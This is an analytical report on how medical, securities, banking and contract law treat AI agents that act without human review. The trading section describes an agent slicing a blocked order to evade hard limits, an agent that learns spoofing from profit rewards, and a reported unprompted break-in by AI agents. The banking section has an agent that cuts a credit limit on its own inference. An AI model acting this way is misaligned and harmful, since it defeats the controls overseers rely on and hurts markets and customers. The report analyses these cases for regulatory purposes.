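Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal device law. Under the FDA's guidance, Nolla's app looks like a device in all three stages, and approval by two physicians does not change that. The app analyses photographs for a medical purpose, and the FDA counts photographs used this way as medical images even if they were taken for another reason. The FDA's examples of devices include software that finds abnormalities in an image and assesses how severe the disease is.

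Doctronic's case depends more on autonomy. Its chatbot works from patients' answers and pharmacy records. As long as a doctor approves each renewal, the company could argue that the chatbot only supports that doctor. It can no longer argue this once the software sends renewals itself. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that software used this way is a device under FDA guidance.

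Doctronic and the state reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law on mitigation agreements, invoked the principle of "doctor, not device" and said the pilot ensures that automation "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment". His description fits a pilot in which doctors approve every order, but not the later phase, in which most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them.

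Bressman's reading follows the guidance more closely, and the exemption does not depend on whether a state also regards the software as a practitioner. But the FDA has not enforced that reading. The agency told reporters in July that it had authorised no AI chatbots, apparently not counting UpDoc's software as one, and it had taken no public action against the pilot. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

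### H.R. 238 and the objections

Federal law also restricts who can prescribe. Pharmacists may dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law" to administer them. Utah could argue that this wording leaves licensing to the states and that its agreements meet the requirement. But the Nolla agreement doesn't look like a practitioner's license, because it grants "regulatory mitigation only" and disclaims any endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI.

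H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would settle the point by allowing AI to count as a practitioner if a state had authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Doctronic would therefore need the FDA's permission even if the bill passed. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the bill had not left committee, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first. Bressman takes the bill's existence as a sign that the law is at least unsettled, but this is weak evidence because members of Congress also propose bills to clarify what they think the law already allows.

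Doctors' objections to the Utah pilots apply equally to the bill. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic programme (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*; the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board's head, the family physician Alan Smith, told reporters that members had learned of the pilot from the news. Smith argues that each renewal is a new medical decision, because a patient who has safely taken a blood thinner for years may since have developed a stomach ulcer, which makes the drug dangerous. The AMA likewise warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes".

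Many state bills to license AI medical services follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank. Adam Meier of the institute attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in the outcome, but that does not rebut Smith's example. Utah has since taken several medications, including one for irregular heartbeats, off Doctronic's list in response to safety concerns. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, says the software has, if anything, been too cautious, often referring uncontroversial requests to doctors.

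Bressman is open to AI prescribing but wants evidence before it starts. The only study of Doctronic's technology available in July came from the company's own scientists, who found that its diagnoses matched human doctors' in 80% of 500 online consultations. They did not test whether it could detect when a renewal had become unsafe. Bressman would license AI much as states license doctors, with common standards of competence and continuing checks, because device review suits software with one narrow task, whereas a general model can do many. UpDoc's later clearance suggests that the FDA can review a language model if its maker confines it to one disease. H.R. 238 would keep that federal review but contains no separate test of the software's competence to prescribe.

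## Automated trading: rules written for orders no human sets

Financial regulators dealt with software that acts alone long before language models existed. When the EU rewrote its trading rules in 2014, programs already placed a large share of orders on stock exchanges, and legislators wrote the rules with them in mind. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading is a replacement definition, because it requires "limited or no human intervention". An agent that trades alone easily meets it, and the EU's markets regulator thinks it also covers a good deal of trading that a person approves. The main American rule applies to the broker that sends an order to the exchange, whatever generated the order. The law on market manipulation is harder to apply to agents, because American prosecutors usually have to prove that somebody intended to manipulate the market.

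### The EU definition and its duties

The Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) has applied since January 2018. Article 4(1)(39) defines trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders", such as whether to place an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. The law firm Macfarlanes writes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that the definition excludes systems that firms use only to route orders to trading venues, confirm orders, process them without determining any trading parameter, or handle completed trades. The definition therefore covers a program that splits an order for 50,000 shares into 100 pieces and picks when to send each one, but not a program that forwards every order to the Paris exchange.

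A firm that trades this way must notify its regulator and follow a technical standard called RTS 6. It must test each algorithm before using it and after any material change, and check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. It must set limits that block orders with an extreme price, value or volume. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, and the firm must have a kill function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

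### Why a click is not enough to escape

On 26 February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, published its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA wrote it partly because some firms might claim that they do no algorithmic trading because a trader must authorise every order before it is sent. ESMA rejects that argument because the trader's approval "does not negate the fact" that an algorithm determined the order's parameters. Trading counts as algorithmic even if the algorithm determines only one parameter.

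ESMA's reading of the directive is reasonable. The phrase "with limited or no human intervention" describes how the algorithm determines the order's parameters, and a person who clicks afterwards has not intervened in that. A binding regulation from 2017 also supports ESMA's reading. Under its Article 18, human intervention counts as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order.

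ESMA's other argument is weaker. It infers from the exclusions that the definition leaves out only trading in which a human determines every parameter, but the exclusions describe kinds of software and do not mention humans. ESMA's conclusion also makes the words "limited or no human intervention" nearly redundant. In effect, it turns a replacement definition into a nearly autonomy-neutral one.

California took the opposite approach to hiring software, exempting it from the state's privacy regulations if a qualified person reviews its output. The difference makes sense because the laws have different purposes. A careful reviewer may save a job applicant from an unfair score. MiFID II's trading rules protect the market from faulty orders, and a trader who approves hundreds of orders a day can't be relied on to catch a misplaced decimal point.

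### Three versions of one trading program

Suppose a small firm in Amsterdam trades shares in a chemicals company with its own money.

In the first version of the software, a model displays a message: "Sales look stronger than analysts expect. Consider buying." The trader decides on 4,000 shares at no more than €31.20 and types in the order. ESMA places this outside the definition because the model only informs the trader of an opportunity. The definition does apply if the trader then hands the order to a program that spreads the 4,000 shares over the afternoon, since that program determines the timing.

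How often the trader follows the model makes no difference, because someone who acts on 1,996 of 2,000 suggestions still sets each price and quantity. By contrast, in the *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, the EU's highest court considered how strongly a lender relied on the score. Disregarding reliance is in some tension with MiFID II, which counts "whether to initiate the order" as a parameter. A trader who accepts nearly every suggestion has in practice left that decision to the model.

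In the second version, the model fills in the order (buy 4,000 shares at €31.20, now) and the trader clicks "send". This is algorithmic trading even if the trader first spends ten minutes studying the company, or lowers the price to €31.10 and leaves the quantity unchanged. There may be some relief from testing, since a September 2015 draft of *RTS 6* (2015) exempted pure investment-decision algorithms whose orders go to market only "by non-automated means and with human intervention". A trader who telephoned the order to a broker might qualify, but one who clicked a button that transmits it probably would not.

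In the third version, the firm gives an agent access to its trading account and the instruction "Make money in chemicals shares, and don't lose more than €50,000 a day." Nobody sees the orders before they reach the exchange. The agent fits the directive's wording because no human intervenes. A lawyer could object that Article 18 refers to decisions made "according to pre-determined parameters", while an agent works out its approach as it goes, but Article 18 only explains when human intervention counts as limited.

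### What the duties mean for an agent

The first problem for the agent is testing. ESMA describes a trading strategy as decision logic that pursues "a defined trading objective", and each strategy must be testable and distinguishable from the others. Suppose the agent trades on company news in the morning. After lunch it detects that two chemicals shares usually move together, and starts buying one and selling the other whenever their prices diverge. That looks like a new, untested strategy, and the firm can't lawfully let the agent improvise one. The firm can confine the agent to strategies that have passed the tests, or make it stop and wait when it comes up with another.

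The EU AI Act's heavier duties can fail to cover unplanned work of this kind, as happened with the office agent that ranked job applicants. MiFID II does not have this gap because its duties depend on what the algorithm does to an order.

ESMA treats "any modification that may alter the behaviour" of an algorithm as material, including retraining, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. If the agent runs on a language model that an outside company updates every few weeks, the firm would have to find out about each update and probably test again.

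ESMA requires "hard blocks" on orders, which a trader must not be able to override alone or get around by slicing a blocked order into smaller ones. If a limit of 10,000 shares blocks an agent's order for 40,000, the agent might well send four orders of 10,000 to reach its goal. ESMA expects firms to check the running total as well as each order, which would catch this if the software recognises the four orders as parts of one. ESMA also recommends coding the limits into the algorithm where possible. With a language model, the limits have to be coded outside the model, in the program that transmits the orders, and the agent must not have permission to edit that program.

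Under MiFID II, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not answer to the trader must both monitor trading in real time. They can cancel orders, suspend the agent in one market, or use the kill function. Individual orders therefore do not need human approval, as long as humans can stop further orders.

The AI Act applies alongside these rules but adds little to them. The Amsterdam agent is an AI system under the Act, but trading is not one of the listed high-risk uses, so the heavier duties do not apply. ESMA wants firms to cover AI in the yearly self-assessment that RTS 6 already requires. It also concludes that trading algorithms "should be explainable", though the provision it relies on requires only that compliance staff have a general understanding of how the algorithms work. A firm could meet that requirement with an agent whose individual trades nobody can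 fully explain, but the firm might not satisfy its supervisor.

### Two American proposals that failed

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and other derivatives, proposed a similar definition in November 2015 in a package called Regulation AT. It covered orders about which a computer made any determination, from the choice of product to the price. An order was exempt only if a natural person entered every parameter by hand and left no further discretion to a computer. The CFTC thus put into its text what ESMA later had to reach by interpretation. Under the proposal, as under the EU rules, a trader who clicks "send" on an order completed by a computer would have been doing algorithmic trading.

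Regulation AT would have required traders to test their algorithms and set limits before orders reached the market, and some would have had to register. The fiercest dispute was over the CFTC's proposal that firms keep their source code, which they regard as their most valuable secret, available for inspection without a subpoena. A revised version in 2016 added safeguards but did not end the opposition. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and in December adopted three short principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. The principles apply to electronic orders whether a person or a program enters them, so nobody has to decide whether an agent's trading is algorithmic. They place the duty on the exchange and do not require traders to test an agent before using it.

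In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets in shares and bonds, proposed a rule on conflicts of interest, such as an app that nudges customers to trade more because the broker earns money on each trade. The rule would have covered technology that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes", and required firms to eliminate or neutralise any conflict from its use that put their interests ahead of the investor's. The definition was autonomy-neutral, since "guides" fits a model that makes suggestions and "directs" fits an agent that trades by itself. Critics complained that it would also cover spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 other unfinished proposals.

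### Rule 15c3-5 and Knight Capital

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule from November 2010, applies to every order, whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent produced it. Before then, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The rule requires a broker with exchange access to have controls that stop orders that exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, are clearly wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these checks.

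Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out its customers' orders. A technician missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a function the firm had not used since 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

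When trading opened on 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and started the old function. Power Peg was designed to send small orders to the market until the customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, and it had not tested the function since, so Power Peg kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers start Power Peg too.

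The episode lasted about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. In October 2013 the firm agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC found that Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, and nobody acted on them.

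Knight's trading that morning involved no AI, and people had placed the original customer orders. The case is still the best argument for a rule that ignores where orders come from, because an investigator would have struggled to say how much people were involved in the trading but could easily see that there was no working limit on the orders the server sent to the exchange.

| Rule | Model suggests, trader enters the order | Model fills in the order, trader clicks | Agent trades alone |
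|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, as ESMA reads it | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Regulation AT (withdrawn 2020) | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| SEC proposal of 2023 (withdrawn 2025) | Covered if a broker or adviser used it with investors | Same | Same |
| Rule 15c3-5 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Agents in ordinary brokerage accounts

Rule 15c3-5 protects the market and the broker much more than the customer. If an agent puts someone's entire savings into one volatile share, the order passes every check as long as the money is in the account.

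According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the brokerage app Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts on 27 May 2026, and several competitors launched similar products between March and June. Robinhood classifies the agents as third-party tools and tells customers that it does not control, supervise or audit them. On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about such products. They worried that Robinhood's description of the agents could let platforms avoid the usual investor protections, and urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal.

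A broker in the EU might find Robinhood's position harder to maintain. ESMA considers a firm that executes orders generated by another market participant's algorithm to be engaged in algorithmic trading itself, and says it must comply with RTS 6. But the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, finds it unclear whether ESMA meant this to apply beyond outsourcing. ESMA may not have been thinking of a private customer with an agent.

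The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's own regulator, has said the most about agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), its chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, listed "trade execution agents" as one of six kinds of agent that firms were starting to explore. These analyse the market, generate strategies and carry out trades "with varying levels of human oversight". The post created no new requirements, and Ruppert described FINRA's rules as technology neutral. The law firm Snell & Wilmer, however, had argued in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) that a firm's obligations shift materially once its AI can act. The two views are compatible, because FINRA's rules on supervision haven't changed but a firm has more to supervise when its software sends orders than when it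 drafts emails.

FINRA is more cautious in its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026. It suggests safeguards that include detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A firm that followed the last suggestion could not run a trade execution agent. But it is only a suggestion, and brokers are already selling products that give agents access to trading systems.

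The CFTC is at an earlier stage. At a public forum on 28 October 2026, its chairman, Michael Selig, gave the example of a refrigerator that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries. He said the current rules assume regulators can identify each market participant and its role, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). He asked whether an agent's developer should have to register, and how a regulator could find the customer behind the agent's trades. The agenda included the question of whether the CFTC's rules apply to agents' transactions at all, but no proposals for new rules, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

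### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Limits on price and size do not catch every kind of harmful order. In spoofing, a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before anyone can accept. Each order may look normal. US derivatives law defines the offence by the trader's state of mind, as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

The first person convicted under that provision, Michael Coscia, used software to place the orders. In 2011 he hired a programmer to write two trading programs for futures markets. A program would place a small order to sell, slightly above the current price, and then several large orders to buy. Other traders saw what looked like strong demand and paid the higher price for the small order. The program then cancelled the large orders and did the same in the other direction. Each full cycle took about two-thirds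 of a second. In roughly ten weeks the programs ran it tens of thousands of times and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

No human decided to cancel any particular order, so prosecutors had to prove intent from the design of the programs. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work like a decoy. The programs cancelled them after a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone began to fill one. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of the small orders resulted in trades, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. Coscia's lawyers argued that the large orders were real because anyone quick enough could have accepted them, and that many lawful orders are also cancelled automatically. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the federal appeals court in Chicago replied that people who place such lawful orders intend to trade if certain conditions hold, whereas Coscia had designed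 his large orders to avoid being filled. The court upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

*Coscia* therefore settles that a person can spoof through a program that acts without review. It offers much less guidance when the program developed the strategy itself. Suppose the Amsterdam firm opens a Chicago office and trains an agent by rewarding it for profit. After thousands of practice runs, the agent has learned to place large orders and withdraw them just before they trade, because prices then tend to move in its favor. Its developers never mentioned decoys and wrote no rule for cancelling orders. Takanobu Mizuta obtained this result in a simulated market in 2020, when a program built without any manipulative aim learned that manipulation was its most profitable strategy.

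A prosecutor could show the same lopsided figures as in *Coscia*, but they would be evidence of what the agent had learned, not of what anyone at the firm wanted. Carelessness is not enough either, since the CFTC's 2013 guidance requires more than recklessness for spoofing. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 without human instruction, the securities lawyer Joseph Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything can substitute for scienter (a guilty state of mind) when no person is behind a financial crime.

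Regulators could already use several other rules in place of a spoofing charge. The CFTC's general rule against manipulation and fraud covers reckless conduct, which might describe a firm that released a profit-seeking agent without checking what it had learned. For shares, a FINRA rule on disruptive trading describes a pattern (orders on one side of the market, a trade on the other, then cancellation) and does not mention intent. Brokers must also supervise their trading, and a firm that failed to notice tens of thousands of cancelled orders has probably not done so. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation goes furthest, prohibiting orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can fine a firm for such orders without proving that anyone meant to mislead, because only the criminal offence requires intent.

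A jury could also infer that a firm had adopted an agent's strategy if a risk manager noticed the pattern and the agent was still trading the same way days later. EU rules require firms to test an agent's behaviour before using it, which makes such knowledge more likely and surprise harder to claim. Regulation AT would have imposed a similar duty on American futures traders. Without that duty, a firm that avoids looking closely at its agent has a better defence to a spoofing charge than one that tests it thoroughly and then lets it trade.

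## US bank guidance on models, which leaves agents out

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold, and American regulators publish guidance on how to check those models. The 2011 version defined a model as a method that turns data into numerical estimates for the bank to use in its decisions. Its replacement, issued on 17 April 2026, covers less software and excludes agents by name. The guidance therefore doesn't cover an agent that changes customers' credit limits, though it still covers a scoring model that the agent uses. Lawyers and bankers disagree about whether the exclusion leaves a dangerous gap or only postpones the subject.

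### Estimates for someone to act on

Model risk management is the work a bank does to find out whether its models are wrong or its staff are misusing them. If a model gives each of 10,000 cardholders a 3% chance of falling 90 days behind on payments within a year, about 300 should do so. If 600 do, the model is badly wrong and the bank has probably been lending too freely. Bankers call this comparison "outcomes analysis".

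The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The full text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), divides a model into three components: one that takes in data and assumptions, one that calculates the estimates, and one that translates them into "useful business information".

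The wording suggests models that assist people, because "business information" implies a reader and the listed uses include "informing business decisions". But the agencies never required the decision-maker to be human. They described model risk as harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs. A program that automatically declines every applicant above a certain score makes decisions based on a model's output, and the guidance covered the scoring model behind it.

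The 2011 guidance told banks to test a model before using it, have it validated by people with no stake in the result, review it at least once a year, and keep an inventory of all their models. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model and have enough influence to get it changed.

It is doubtful that an agent would have counted as a model under this definition. The agencies accepted qualitative inputs, such as expert opinion, only if the output was "quantitative in nature". A language model calculates probabilities internally, but its output is text. If an agent sets a new credit limit of $2,000, the output is a number, but it is a decision rather than an estimate. For methods outside the definition, the agencies asked only for "a rigorous control process", in a footnote.

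### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) joined the other two agencies in issuing the replacement. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). A method now counts as a model only if it is "complex" and uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and fixed rules not based on such theory. They expect the guidance to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely on many complex models.

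The new guidance is also weaker. Neither version was formally binding, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), points out that the 2011 text, SR 11-7, referred to "supervisory expectations" and left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it. The Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules. Under the 2026 text, which also drops the yearly review, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

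In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They do not define "generative" or "agentic". They add that the guidance still applies to other AI models, and that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The OCC put the exclusion in the main text of its covering bulletin but left out the sentence about a bank's own governance.

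The exclusion applies regardless of human involvement, so it covers both a language model that only drafts memos for a credit officer and an agent that lends money unattended. The stated reason is novelty. That would be more convincing if the guidance set detailed requirements, which go out of date quickly, but it sets general principles that banks are free to ignore. The agencies did face a practical difficulty, because nobody has settled how to validate these systems. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC's spring risk report mentioned "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving".

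### An agent that cuts credit limits

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets has validated a statistical scoring model for deciding on new card applications. The bank gives an agent access to the model, customers' records and the program that sets credit limits, and a manager types "Reduce our card losses this quarter." For one existing customer, the agent requests a score and gets a 4% chance of default. It also finds a note that the customer once asked about a payment holiday, and cuts the limit from $8,000 to $2,000. Nobody at the bank learns of the change until the customer's card is declined at a petrol station.

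The scoring model stays in scope because it is a traditional statistical model, and the agencies assess each model by its purpose and use. The bank could argue that the model has become part of an "agentic AI model", but by that argument any model would fall outside the guidance as soon as someone connected an agent to it. The 2011 guidance already recognised that banks usually embed models in larger information systems.

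The guidance is also somewhat relevant to how the agent uses the score. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies consider it sound practice to analyse the new use and review the existing controls. The bank validated this model on people applying for a card, but the agent applies it to people who already have one. The agencies also want closer oversight of models whose output matters more to the business, and this model's output matters more once an agent consults it about every account.

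All of this concerns the score, which may be accurate. If 4% of such customers do default, outcomes analysis will show no error. If the agent made a mistake, it was in how it interpreted an old note about a payment holiday, and the guidance does not cover that step.

The guidance didn't cover the equivalent step in older systems either. Before the bank had the agent, it might have used a fixed rule that halved the limit of every customer with a score above 8%. That rule would not normally count as a model, but a validator could read it in a minute and know what it would do to every account. The agent may treat two customers with the same score differently, so it needs much more testing than the rule did.

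The exclusion also means that the guidance stops applying if the bank retires the scoring model and has the agent's language model estimate the chance of default instead. The bank still gets the same kind of number for the same purpose, but from a system that is harder to check.

| Part of the system | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical scoring model | Covered | Covered |
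| Language model that estimates the same risk | Probably covered | Excluded |
| Fixed rule that changes the limit | Probably not covered | Normally not covered |
| Agent that changes the limit | Doubtful | Excluded |

Other law may still apply to the cut, including the rules on automated decisions about people's credit.

### A gap or a postponement

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the exclusion leaves a gap. It accepts that applying the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) rigidly to language models was slowing down careful banks, so the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit. But it objects that they put nothing in its place. Under SR 11-7, every model had a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Agents often work in groups, where one agent's output becomes the next one's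 input, and a mistake can pass through the whole process without anyone being responsible for it.

The older guidance was broader than this suggests, because it called for banks to evaluate how a model's results affect other models that rely on them. But the piece is right about where the risk is heading. In the spring report that mentioned validation problems, the OCC wrote that banks may consider expanding their use of agentic AI to "material financial decisions". State attorneys general are also worried, and Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that they want Congress to do the opposite of the federal banking agencies, which "spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance".

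Sullivan & Cromwell read the exclusion as a postponement and believe the agencies intend to return to the subject. In the firm's view, agents are still subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to everything a bank does. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks must still address the risks of these systems.

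This is the better reading of the text. The footnote that contains the exclusion also tells banks to work out their own controls, and a bank's duty to operate safely and soundly does not depend on whether its software is a model. If examiners found that the credit-limit agent kept no log, had no cap on the size of its cuts and had nobody responsible for it, they could object without mentioning model guidance. The exclusion also matters less than it seems to, because even the banks that the guidance covers are free not to follow it. Banks that use agents do, however, lack an agreed account of what adequate testing involves.

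The general expectations are only useful if examiners enforce them, and federal regulators have recently adopted policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the regulators to drop those policies because of risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The policies matter for an agent like this one because it may make thousands of errors that are each too small to threaten the bank.

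### The promised request for information

In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future". Agencies use such requests to collect facts and opinions from banks and the public before deciding whether to act, and the requests impose no rules. This one is supposed to address model risk management, in particular banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

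On 9 July 2026, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request among bulletins 42 to 47, the last of which is dated 11 September, although one of them seeks comments on proposed guidance about banks' outside suppliers. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued the request since then. They have announced its subject but not its questions.

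Regulators have meanwhile been asking banks about AI privately, in writing and in conversation. Unnamed sources in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* said officials wanted to understand how banks use AI and were "not yet being prescriptive". State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have gone further. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners can use to inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

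### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. Despite its title, it covers AI that banks already use. The OCC took the term from Executive Order 14434 and applies it to the technologies that officials previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The principles in the April guidance apply to non-generative and non-agentic models. In a footnote linking the framework to that guidance, the OCC describes the framework as "more applicable" to generative and agentic models.

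The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow more serious. Examiners may judge the risk by those consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", or how much the bank has handed over to the software. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. The April guidance, by contrast, excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, even if those rules can move money.

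According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework distinguishes a human in the loop from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene in practice. The choice may depend on the volume of actions and on whether the bank can reverse them. The bank in the example can restore an $8,000 limit in seconds, but it can't undo the refusal at the petrol station, which is a reason to have someone approve at least the largest cuts. The framework also suggests that, before using an agent, a bank may record which systems the agent can enter, what it may do there and when a person must review its work. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" too, so parts of the April guidance could still apply informally to the systems it excludes.

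The framework is only a resource for examiners and creates no enforceable standards. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

The OCC cites the 2020 federal statute for its definition of artificial intelligence, which includes the phrase "human-defined objectives". On the narrow reading, that definition might exclude the credit-limit agent, because nobody asked it to penalise people who inquire about payment holidays. The OCC evidently reads the phrase broadly, since it uses the definition in a document written largely with agents in mind. A bank has little reason to challenge that reading, because winning would not free it from any duty.

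## Contracts made by software: the "electronic agent"

Contract law has covered unattended software since 1999, whereas American bank regulators left AI agents out of their guidance on models because the technology was new. Statutes in nearly every state define an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does, and they allow such programs to make binding contracts. An AI agent easily meets this definition. The harder case is an agent that agrees to something its user never wanted. The statutes leave that case to older rules on mistake, which depend on what someone knew or believed.

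### The 1999 act and its federal counterpart

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission, drafts statutes for American states to adopt. It approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, in July 1999, and 49 of the 50 states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Four of its sections are important for agents:

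- Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means "used independently" to start an action or respond to electronic messages "without review or action by an individual".
- Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person", which the other side may prove in any manner.
- Section 10 sets rules for changes and errors in electronic messages between the parties.
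- Section 14 allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms.

The drafters had simple programs in mind. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts when stocks run low, and a supplier's computer confirms the order. UETA removes the objection that a contract is electronic or that nobody reviewed it, and leaves the rest of contract law as it was. The drafters stressed that it is not a general contracting statute.

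The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has almost the same definition, but specifies that there is no human review "at the time of the action or response". It prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie reads this condition as leaving courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, explains that E-SIGN lets states replace its rules by adopting UETA. State law therefore usually governs. New York has not adopted UETA, but has its own statute that is much the same as E-SIGN in substance.

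Section 2(6) is a replacement definition because it applies only where nobody reviews the action. Similar wording in California's privacy regulations gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer. Adding one to a purchase achieves very little, because the company is still bound. If a manager reads the order and clicks "I agree", the click is an electronic signature, and the company is bound by the manager's act instead of the program's.

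### "Autonomously, and not just automatically"

The official comment on section 2(6) describes an electronic agent employed by a person as "a tool of that person". The drafters reason that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, "since the tool has no independent volition of its own".

The drafters then admitted that the act assumes software can only follow its preset programming, but they thought this might change within the act's useful life. Quoting a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, they wrote that computers might come to learn from experience, modify their own instructions and devise new ones. Such programs could act "autonomously, and not just automatically". If that happened, they wrote, "courts may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

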